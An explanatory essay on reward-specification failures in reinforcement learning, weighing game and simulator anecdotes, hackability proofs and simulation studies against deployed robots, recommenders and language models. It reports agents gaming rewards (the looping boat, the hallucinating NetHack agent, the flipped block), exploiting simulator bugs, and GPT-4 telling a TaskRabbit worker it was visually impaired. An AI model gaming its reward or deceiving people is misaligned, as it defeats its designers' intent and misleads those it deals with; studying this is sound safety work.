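# What reward-specification failures in reinforcement learning imply for robots, autonomous systems and recommender systems in use

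## What is a reward-specification failure, and which systems in use learn from rewards?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries actions, a formula turns the results into a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to collect more reward. Engineers use RL for game-playing programs, walking robots, language models and recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post a person sees. Its best-known weakness is that designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they reward something they can measure, and a system can score very well on that measure while doing the task badly. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of such failures by April 2020 (*Specification gaming*, 2020). The famous ones come from games and simulated robots, and people often cite them as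 warnings about products that millions use.

### How reinforcement learning works

The usual mathematical description has a few parts. At each moment the learning system, or agent, is in some *state*, which is everything about its situation that bears on what happens next. It picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and the reward function pays out a number. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, nowadays usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

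G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, explains the idea with a household robot that learns to put a mug in the sink. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot stands three steps from the sink. It gets 10 points for putting the mug in, which ends the task. It also gets 1 point for every step towards the sink, so that it has some reward to learn from before it first succeeds. It loses no points for stepping away from the sink.

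A robot that walks straight to deliver the mug earns 1, 1 and then 11 points. One that paces forward and back forever earns 1 point every second step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the straight walk has a return of 10.8 and pacing has a return of 5.3, so training should produce a useful robot. With γ at 0.99, distant rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones. The straight walk then returns 12.8 and pacing returns 50.3, so the best possible policy never delivers the mug. Subtracting a point for each step away fixes this, because pacing then returns only about half a point at either setting.

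Engineers call such intermediate rewards "shaping rewards". Krakovna and colleagues warn that these rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means, roughly, that an agent loses as much reward by moving away from the goal as it gained by moving toward it.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard real-world example, which involves a video game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough, and they used it as the reward when they added the game to an internal benchmark for RL systems.

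Instead of finishing the race, the trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after being hit. It drove in a large circle there, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. Along the way it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course in the normal way.

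Dharna and colleagues argue that the course contributed as much to the failure as the reward did. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a sensible way to get it to follow the path, provided the items don't reappear. If they do, the agent can keep collecting the same items instead of moving on. They think the agent would probably not have gone in circles if the course had no lagoon or the targets were in slightly different places. They ran no experiment to check this, but the mug robot example supports their view. Its reward is faulty only because the robot can walk backwards without penalty and has enough time for pacing to be worthwhile. Certifying a reward function therefore requires knowing the environment where the agent will collect the reward, as well as reading the function.

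The story supports the claims that the reward was flawed and that a learner exploited the flaw. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. Anyone who uses the story as a warning about a product has to show that the product's reward is flawed, that a learner exploits the flaw, and that this causes harm.

### The definitions, and Goodhart's law

A *reward-specification failure* occurs when a reward function ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, judged by the true objective. The true objective is what the designers, or the people the system affects, want. These groups can want different things, so it matters whose objective is meant. In CoastRunners, it is the researchers' objective.

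A reward-specification failure is a gap between what a system's designers want and what they write down. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call these the ideal specification and the design specification, and they call what the system then does the revealed specification. In the boat example, the designers wanted the boat to win the race, they rewarded the game score, and the boat circled in a lagoon.

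*Specification gaming*, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that earns high reward by exploiting such a failure. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. (Later work gives reward hacking stricter mathematical definitions.)

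A reward function can be flawed for a long time without any agent gaming it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight mistake in the reward that a poorer algorithm would never find, so reward functions have to improve as algorithms do. They also note that gaming isn't always a fault. If a benchmark is meant to test whether an algorithm can maximise a score, the lagoon agent passed.

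The general pattern is called *Goodhart's law*, a term from economics, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the boat race, the targets that earn points lie along the route, so a player who is trying to race will also collect points. The score is a fair measure of racing only while players behave that way, and a search for the highest score is not limited to playing that way.

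Dharna and colleagues describe a larger example from a 2021 competition on NetHack, an old text-based dungeon game. Winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bringing it back up. Agents almost never manage this, so a reward for winning alone would teach them nothing. Designers therefore had little choice but to use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and researchers commonly use the game score. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. The law describes a risk and doesn't hold in every case, though. OpenAI acknowledges in its own post that imperfect proxies often work well.

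### Failures that look similar

Other failures can look just like specification gaming from outside. A good way to tell them apart is to check how much reward the designers' function gave the bad behaviour in the environment where it happened. The boat earned more reward by circling than by racing in the actual game, so its circling was specification gaming.

A *simulator exploit* is a behavior that earns reward only because the simulation is wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 case in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing and could even put out fireballs as they formed. The trick doesn't work in the real game, and Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy will fail there. The problem was in the network's imitation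 of the game, so the reward didn't need to change.

Krakovna and colleagues count simulator bugs as specification gaming because they treat the training environment as part of the specification. Dharna and colleagues put these bugs in a separate category, based on whether the natural fix is to the reward or to the environment, but admit that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction is useful for robots and vehicles because a loophole in the reward may well still work on the real machine, while a trick that depends on faulty simulated physics will not.

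An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which it runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, which matched what the designers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and still ran to the end, so it received no reward.

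CoinRun differs from the boat race because of that zero, and it also needs a different fix. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it wherever it was. More varied training fixed the problem without any change to the reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

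The last kind of failure is the *ordinary software fault*. The program that reads the mug robot's wrist sensor might crash, causing the grip to loosen and the mug to break, even though the reward function would have penalised the breakage and the policy had chosen a sensible action. Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still fail for reasons unrelated to specification.

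### Where reinforcement learning is in use

An important difference between systems in use is whether they are still learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual practice as "train-then-fix", in which engineers train a policy, freeze it and release it.

Walking robots learn from rewards. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) call RL the primary learning-based approach to locomotion. They moved a policy from simulation to a commercial four-legged robot with no further training. In *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, Boston Dynamics describes training part of the walking controller for Spot, its four-legged inspection robot, in over a million simulations with varying stairs, terrain and friction. The reward had terms for following navigation commands and for not falling or bumping into things. Engineers then tried the policy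 on an in-house fleet that runs for more than 2,000 hours a week, and the company released it to customers as a software update. When a robot in the test fleet falls, engineers recreate the fall in simulation if they can and use it in training or testing.

Behdin and colleagues put two well-known research systems in the same group, one that steered stratospheric balloons and one that controlled the plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. Driving software also mostly reaches cars as numbered releases, and companies disclose little about how much of it comes from RL. Some of it may involve no reward, because a vehicle can learn by imitating recordings of human drivers, as Rudner and Toner observe. Most large language models belong in this group too. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, then use RL to teach skills such as mathematics and coding, and release a new version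 every few months.

Other systems retrain on a schedule. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes learning within a deployment from learning between deployments, and these systems do the second. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, describes a controller for the cooling plants of two commercial buildings. Its reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in each five-minute step. Comfort and safety are separate limits, and the controller hands back to the building's older rule-based system when it can find no safe action. Engineers retrained it daily on all the data collected so far. In trials of about three months, it saved 9 percent of the energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. Rawat does not count Google's data-centre cooling, which is cited more often, as confirmed RL because it lacks a public primary source. He also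 describes a stock-ordering policy at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that covers over 100,000 products and is retrained roughly every six weeks.

Recommender systems come closest to learning continuously. Rawat's account of YouTube, which rests on a 2019 paper, describes an RL component that proposes candidate videos and trains continuously on user data less than 24 hours old. A policy that decides whether to send a push notification retrains every day on the data it has itself produced. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, is updated more often. According to Behdin and colleagues, its makers collect users' responses and release an updated model every one and a half to two hours. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft used a system for matching drivers to riders that updates itself from each outcome as it comes in.

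A frozen policy can exploit only the loopholes it found in training, because nothing adjusts it at a customer's site. If a flaw in Spot's reward led to behavior that earned reward on real floors as well as simulated ones, every robot with that release would show the behavior from the first day, and engineers would have had a chance to see it on their own fleet. The policy can still fail when conditions differ from those in training, or come to differ as joints wear and floors get slippery.

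A policy that keeps learning after deployment can find loopholes that exist only in the live environment, which for a recommender includes people. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a system that changes a user's preferences by repeatedly suggesting certain content, so that later data reflect the changed preferences. A frozen recommender might change its users just as much, but no further training would steer it towards whichever changes raise the reward. Scheduled retraining creates the same risk more slowly and allows time to inspect each new version, although daily updates probably leave little time for this.

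Behdin and colleagues want more systems to keep learning. They answer the objection that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively before release by arguing that fixed policies degrade as the world changes, which is also dangerous. That is a fair reply for a robot arm with worn joints. But their case covers only deployments where the feedback "exists and can be trusted", and they list click-through rates among the reliable kinds. If clicks are a poor proxy for what users want, that is a reason against continued learning, because each further round gives the policy another chance to exploit the difference.

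## Why would failures in games tell us anything about robots, cars and feeds?

A boat circling in a video game seems like weak evidence about a delivery robot or a video feed. Connecting them requires a *transfer argument*, a reason to think that a finding from games or simulators also holds for systems in use. People have offered five. One starts from mathematics, another from the growing skill of learning algorithms, and a third from the difficulty of writing down real goals. A fourth is based on the number of cases that researchers have collected. The fifth is that recommender systems already have reward-specification failures, so no comparison with games is needed.

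### On paper, an exploit always exists

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that almost no proxy qualifies. If the agent may follow any policy, including ones that choose partly at random, two different reward functions meet the condition only when one is constant, meaning that it gives the same reward whatever the agent does.

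That proof does not depend on the setting being a game. If a car's reward function departs from what its designers want, some change to the car's policy will raise the reward and make the driving worse. The argument needs no evidence about cars, but it establishes only that a bad policy exists, not that training would reach it or how much worse the driving would be.

"Any policy at all" also covers a great many policies, and engineers who cap a car's speed in separate code have ruled some of them out. So it is fair to reply that real systems have a narrower range of actions and more checks than game agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, takes the result to mean that most practical reward functions are hackable "to some degree", and the degree is what matters for a product.

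### Better learners find more flaws

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a strong algorithm can find loopholes a weaker one would miss, and their point applies in any setting. If they are right, a system's clean record so far is a poor guide to how its successor will behave. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) extends the worry to paid work with hypothetical cases. A policy rewarded for making money on the stock market might manipulate the market illegally, and one rewarded for novel scientific findings might falsify data.

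One anecdote that Dharna and colleagues collected illustrates this argument. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on a NetHack task in which the player must find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon. Earlier methods often failed, and the new agent had a success rate of 40 percent. When the researchers looked at how it was playing, they found that it stayed on the first level, hunted down a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. Eating the mold makes the player's character hallucinate, so that every monster keeps changing its appearance at random, and often one beside the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The reward function checked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the player, so the agent received the reward.

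No earlier algorithm tested on the task had found this trick. The researchers guess that building part of their agent's reward from a language model's estimates of progress helped it explore more effectively and so reach rarer parts of the game.

In another anecdote from the collection, skill apparently closed a loophole rather than opening one. OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, a game in which players make tools from materials they gather. A glitch in the recipe menu puts a useless item in the player's inventory without any crafting, and the reward function counted that item. An agent that had first learned from a broad range of human play exploited the glitch and never learned to make even a wooden pickaxe. An agent that had learned only from the first few minutes of human games, when players make basic tools, avoided it. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent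 can reliably make and use real tools, it loses more reward later by taking the shortcut than it gains now. Both this explanation and the one for the earlier anecdote are guesses made after single experiments.

The argument from capability also holds only if learners in products get enough practice to find the flaws. A recommender with millions of users does, but some other learners don't. The cooling-plant controller, which acts every five minutes, makes about 26,000 decisions in three months. Dharna and colleagues note that an agent learning the game *Pokémon Red* may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns its first significant reward.

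### Real goals are harder to write down

Rudner and Toner argue that a good proxy gets harder to find as the task gets more complex. They think machine learning has made the most progress where finding one was fairly easy. In image recognition, for example, counting mistakes on a set of labelled pictures works well enough.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary cleaning robot. Its designers want a clean office, but the robot has only an imperfect view of it, so they might reward the robot for not seeing any mess. The robot could then collect the reward by closing its eyes. They might instead reward it for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes along with successful cleaning. The robot could then pour bleach down the drain.

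Krakovna and colleagues add that designers make assumptions without noticing. In their example, also imaginary, the designers of a traffic management system might never have considered that the routing infrastructure could contain bugs or security holes, which a sufficiently clever agent might find. The system might also make drivers easier to satisfy by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. An agent that deals with people can change what they want, which is impossible for an agent inside a sealed simulator.

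This is probably the most convincing of the general arguments, but it doesn't apply equally to every system. A cooling plant's energy use is easier to specify than good play in NetHack, while an evening well spent watching videos is much harder. Rudner and Toner themselves judged in December 2021 that the vast majority of machine-learning systems in use did narrow, well-defined tasks, often alongside explicit rules that blocked bad behaviour. They thought specification problems were unlikely to cause major harm in such cases and expected trouble as systems took on more complex work. Language-model agents that write and run their own code don't fit that description of narrow tasks, so the 2021 judgement is less reassuring now.

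### Testing, checks and faulty simulators

Engineers don't have to release the first policy that scores well. Rudner and Toner say that the simplest specification problems usually become obvious long before release. Many of the anecdotes support this, since they end with a researcher noticing something odd and fixing it. Peter Whidden, for example, rewarded an agent in *Pokémon Red* for reaching screens unlike any it had seen, to encourage it to explore. It stopped in the first town, where animated flowers and water kept producing new screens. He raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent moved on.

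Fixing one exploit doesn't rule out others. Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space that at first had no edges. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

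Box surfing exploits a simulator bug and would fail on a real floor. Krakovna and colleagues raise the objection that such cases can seem irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs. They answer that the underlying fault is a false assumption by the designers, and that designers make false assumptions about the real world too. That is reasonable, but the only example they give of this is the imaginary traffic system. The objection still mostly holds for a robot that learns in simulation, because engineers should see such a trick fail in the first hardware trial.

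Restricting a controller's actions fixed one such failure on a real machine. Researchers used RL to control the plasma in a tokamak fusion reactor. Their first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists who ran the machine asked the team not to use that strategy again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and it then controlled the plasma without the strain. An engineer would have known not to use the coils this way, but nobody had thought to write that down, so the team added the restriction only after people had seen the problem on the reactor itself.

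Limiting what a system can do is less of a safeguard for a feed. A recommender may only choose what to show next, but its choices affect people, and the effects can build up over months. Rudner and Toner worry most about failures that tests miss because they develop slowly or appear only at large scale.

### Feeds as a failure already in use

Rudner and Toner's main example of a slow failure is social media. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube use machine learning to keep people engaged, and measure engagement by, for example, time on the site and the probability of a click. Rudner and Toner write that disinformation and extremist content can apparently be highly engaging for certain users, so the system learns to show it to them. If that is right, recommenders have already failed in this way, and we don't need to infer the risk from failures in boat-racing games.

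It is hard to establish that a feed's reward was flawed. Rudner and Toner write that the ideal specification "would presumably be to maximize user engagement without radicalizing subsets of users". The word "presumably" marks a guess about what the companies want. A company might want engagement and accept the side effects. The reward would then be correctly specified by the company's objective, though perhaps not by the users'. Critics who call a feed misspecified therefore have to say whose objective they mean.

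Even a complete case against feeds would say little about robots or cars, which mostly run frozen policies.

Rudner and Toner also cite a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants. Engineers trained it on the résumés of past hires, and it learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". This is a good example of a poor proxy, but the tool learned to copy past decisions rather than seek a reward by trial and error. Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how far Amazon used it.

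### What the collections contain

The remaining argument, from collected cases, appeared in 2016 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which said that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem" because it had turned up in so many different domains. People have since collected many more examples. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman and colleagues, compiles anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Victoria Krakovna has kept a public list since 2018, and anyone can submit a case through an online form.

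The newest collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna and colleagues, August 2026), has 26 anecdotes that represent the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts, mostly from the scientists involved, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and posts. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave, so nearly all the cases surprised people who were trying to do something else. This makes them better evidence than staged tests.

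The three collections overlap, so adding their totals would count some cases more than once. Lehman and Krakovna both helped write *AI Finds A Way*. At least a dozen entries on Krakovna's list came from Lehman's collection, and at least five of the 26 new anecdotes, including the boat race and the hide-and-seek game, were already on her list.

None of those 26 comes from a system in service, and several aren't failures, such as the Go program AlphaGo playing a move that astonished experts. Apart from the tokamak, the closest to everyday use are an evolved circuit that turned out to be picking up radio signals from nearby computers and a safety test of the language model GPT-4. In that test, the model told a worker on the errand-hiring site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved an anti-bot puzzle for it. The worker was a real person, but researchers had suggested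 hiring someone and relayed the messages.

Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, gives much the same result. In a copy from April 2024, none of the first 52 entries, which run alphabetically from "Aircraft landing" to "Soccer", describes a product that customers were using. In the aircraft entry, for example, the program landed its aircraft in a simulator and got a perfect score by exploiting overflow errors, which made enormous forces register as zero.

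At least four of the 52 cases involved physical equipment: a Lego robot for teaching, two evolved circuits and a home vacuum cleaner. About 20 come from evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, rather than from RL. About ten depend on faulty simulated physics or a faulty learned model of the world, so the objection about simulator exploits applies to perhaps a fifth of the cases.

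*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the list as documenting "dozens of real cases". The cases did happen, but a reader could easily take "real" to mean that they happened in the real world.

### Why a list gives no rate

Estimating how often RL systems game their rewards requires counting the systems that don't as well, but people don't submit those to collections of examples. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had "surprised its creators, especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached researchers who had told them such stories before, for instance over drinks at a conference. The number of reported cases also depends on publicity. According to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that announced Krakovna's list, a burst of attention had brought in a number of new submissions.

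These are sensible ways to find good anecdotes, but they can't measure how common the problem is. The same list of sixty cases could come from 600 training runs, a rate of 10 percent, or from 6 million, a rate of 0.001 percent.

The closest thing to a rate in the collections is a remark by Dharna and colleagues that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. This testimony has some value, but it is about whether loopholes exist, and a trained policy may never use them.

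Because the denominator is missing, the lack of products on the lists isn't reassuring either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research projects and commercial products had each produced 500 cases, and that researchers write up one case in ten while companies write up one in a thousand. The lists would then contain about 50 research cases and most likely no commercial ones, or perhaps one. We would therefore expect a count of zero whether products had never gamed their rewards or had done so hundreds of times.

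The lists do show that specification gaming happens with different algorithms and different kinds of reward, including rewards based on human judgement, as with the robot claw that only appeared to grasp an object. With fifty loopholes listed, many in the work of specialists, it is hard to believe that the next designer will foresee every one, even if any single loophole looks obvious in hindsight. This weakens the common reaction to a single case that the designers should simply have closed the loophole.

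Failures in games are a good reason to test a product, but they aren't evidence that the product fails. Dharna and colleagues rightly say that it would be concerning if the boat-racing agents were driving real cars. But those agents drove in circles while on fire, and a car that did the same would fail its first test.

### The vacuum cleaner and the drone

Two popular stories seem to fill the gap, because both involve machines that people use outside research. The first is about a home vacuum robot. *Specification Gaming Examples* traces it to a tweet from someone using the name Custard Smingleigh, which reached the list through a Tumblr blog. The writer describes connecting a neural network to a Roomba to make it get around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, "because there are no bumpers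 on the back".

If the story is true, it is a textbook case of a misspecified reward on a physical machine. The reward counted presses on a sensor, but the owner cared about collisions, and once the robot turned round it could collide without pressing the sensor. The story is quite believable, because a Lego teaching robot on the same list, described in a 2004 paper by Peter Vamplew, failed in a similar way. It was rewarded for staying on a track and learned to reverse along a straight stretch instead of following the track round a bend. But the entry for the vacuum cleaner cites no paper and links to no video, so the evidence is one person's word. Even if true, it was a hobbyist's experiment on their own appliance that did not involve the manufacturer's software, and the tweet mentions no damage.

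There is less evidence for the drone story. In 2023 a US Air Force officer told a conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying targets. It lost points when its human operator refused permission to strike, so it killed the operator. News reports presented this as a test that had gone wrong. The officer later described it as a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation. The imagined reward was obviously flawed, since it gave points for destroying targets and deducted none for attacking the drone's own side. But no learner ever exploited that flaw, so the story is only a hypothetical example, like the cleaning robot that closes its eyes.

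## What do proofs and simulations show about optimising a flawed reward harder?

An anecdote usually records one training run with one learner, so it can't show what happens as learners get better at maximising the same flawed reward. Some researchers have proved theorems about this, and others have trained agents of different sizes in simulators where they defined both the proxy reward and the true one, so they could measure both. Nobody can do that with a product, because engineers who could compute the true objective would train on it.

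### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Skalse and colleagues compare reward functions by how they rank policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two functions are *hackable* if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

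Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Its owner values each clean room at 1 point. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no change that raises its reward makes the house worse for the owner, so this proxy is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

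The safe version works only because the robot has just eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. A robot that can also act at random has many more. Suppose it cleans the attic on half of all days and otherwise does nothing. It earns 0.5 points a day under the proxy, and its cleaning is worth 0.5 points a day to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns nothing under the proxy but is worth 1 point a day to the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

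The proof that almost no proxy is unhackable generalises this example. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two reward functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small shift in those frequencies raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. That shift is possible whenever the policy's action probabilities can be adjusted freely.

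The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that a competent learner might end up with, either those that come within some small margin of the best possible proxy score or those that nearly always pick the same action in a given state. The proof requires only that a policy have a little room to vary in every direction, and both restrictions leave that room.

Things improve if a system can follow only a finite list of policies. Every true reward function then has at least one unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't just reproduce the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second theorem. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that isn't constant must either agree with the true reward or reverse it, so the list has to be more varied than that. (The exact condition is that the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie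 on one line.)

A heating controller that picks one of ten fixed schedules might therefore have a safe proxy. Its designers would still have to find it, and whether a proxy is safe can depend on values they don't know precisely. For example, suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans. If the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, it is hackable, because it gives more points for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone, while the owner prefers the kitchen.

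The definition is very strict because it counts any reversal, however small the loss and however unlikely a learner is to come across it. It also counts reversals in the harmless direction. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, yet a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would be enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable. In 2022 they judged that people had usually managed to avoid specification gaming in practice. They advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a safe setting and validating it before release, which is close to what Boston Dynamics does with Spot.

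### Learning in an imperfect simulator

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour from a simulator even when the reward is right, as happened to the agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of Doom. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies Skalse and colleagues' approach to rewards to learned simulators of this kind, called world models. A world model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that if policies can vary freely, the only unexploitable models are those that rank all policies in their true order and those that give every policy the same score. Even with a finite list of policies, a safe imperfect model may not exist. The paper gives an example that has none, although it meets all the conditions for a safe proxy reward.

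For engineers, the size of a reversal matters more than its existence. The paper therefore ignores a reversal unless the model and reality favour opposite policies by more than some tolerance ε. Let δ be the model's worst error, meaning the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states for any single action. If each step pays between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the learner, is at most

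H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If ε is 1, the maximum reward for a single step, a model with a worst error of 1 percent is safe for a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps, or ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second, requires a worst error of about 0.01 percent. Because errors accumulate, planning ten times as far requires a model roughly a hundred times as accurate.

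No better guarantee is possible from ε and δ alone, but this one is hard to use for a robot. In a simulator without randomness, this measure counts a prediction as completely wrong unless it is exactly right, even if it misplaces a foot by only a millimetre. The worst error can then be 100 percent, which gives a safe horizon of two steps. Robots trained in simulators do walk, so the bound must be far too pessimistic for them. The paper covers only worlds with finitely many states and leaves continuous ones, such as a robot's, to later work.

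### Leaving out something people value

These theorems do not show how much harm an exploit does or whether training moves towards it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make more progress on these questions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* by studying one common flaw, a proxy that omits something people care about.

Suppose a delivery robot has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, s, and care, c. Its true value to customers is √s + √c, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The reward counts only speed. The robot starts with s = 2 and c = 8, for a value of 4.24. As training moves effort from care to speed, the value rises to 4.47 at s = 5. It then falls, returning to 4.24 at s = 8 and reaching 3.16 at s = 10, when the robot takes no care.

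Optimising the proxy improves the customers' verdict at first but later worsens it. An engineer who checked the robot at s = 5 would find that both the reward and the verdict had improved since the start, and might reasonably decide to train it for longer.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows any number of valued attributes but limits how much of them the world can provide at once. They prove that if optimisation converges, it leaves every attribute omitted from the reward at its lowest possible level. This happens because if the delivery robot were still taking any care, it could trade a little of it for speed and earn more reward.

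They also work out when the loss has no limit. Roughly, any extreme enough state of the world must be either impossible to reach or very bad, and at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall very low. In the delivery robot example, care can't go below zero, so the value ends up only about a quarter below where it started. A proxy that omitted pedestrian safety could do much more damage.

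"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its result with a recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers reward revenue and engagement quality because they are easier to measure than well-being. Total value rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it began, whichever two attributes they reward. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the attributes competing for a fixed supply of attention and screen space. The argument would fail if a platform could keep raising revenue without reducing well-being, and the model doesn't settle whether real platforms can.

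Two remedies follow from the model. If a system can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to do when nobody has a list of those attributes. People can also revise the proxy at regular intervals to reward whatever matters most at that point. For the delivery robot, that means rewarding care once s passes 5. Revision is guaranteed to help only if the system gives things up solely in exchange for more proxy reward, and if it changes the world slowly compared with how fast the people watching it can respond. That last condition is easier to meet with a frozen robot policy than with a recommender that retrains every day.

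### Better learners in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable learners do worse by the true objective when they train on the same flawed reward. They used simulators of highway traffic, of an epidemic with data from Austin, Texas, and of blood glucose in a patient with type 1 diabetes, as well as the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine proxy rewards, each with a deliberate flaw of one of three types:

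- *Misweighting*: the proxy covers the right things in the wrong proportions, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little.
- *Ontological* misspecification: the proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- *Scope* misspecification: the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area, such as traffic on highways but not on local streets.

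They then trained policies with neural networks that differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator, and scored each policy by the true reward.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
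| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
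| Blood glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly once the networks reached a certain size. Misweighting lowered it in one case out of four, while the other types lowered it in four out of five. With so few cases, that difference could be chance, but it fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because a learner still has some reason to protect something its proxy underweights but no reason to protect something the proxy omits.

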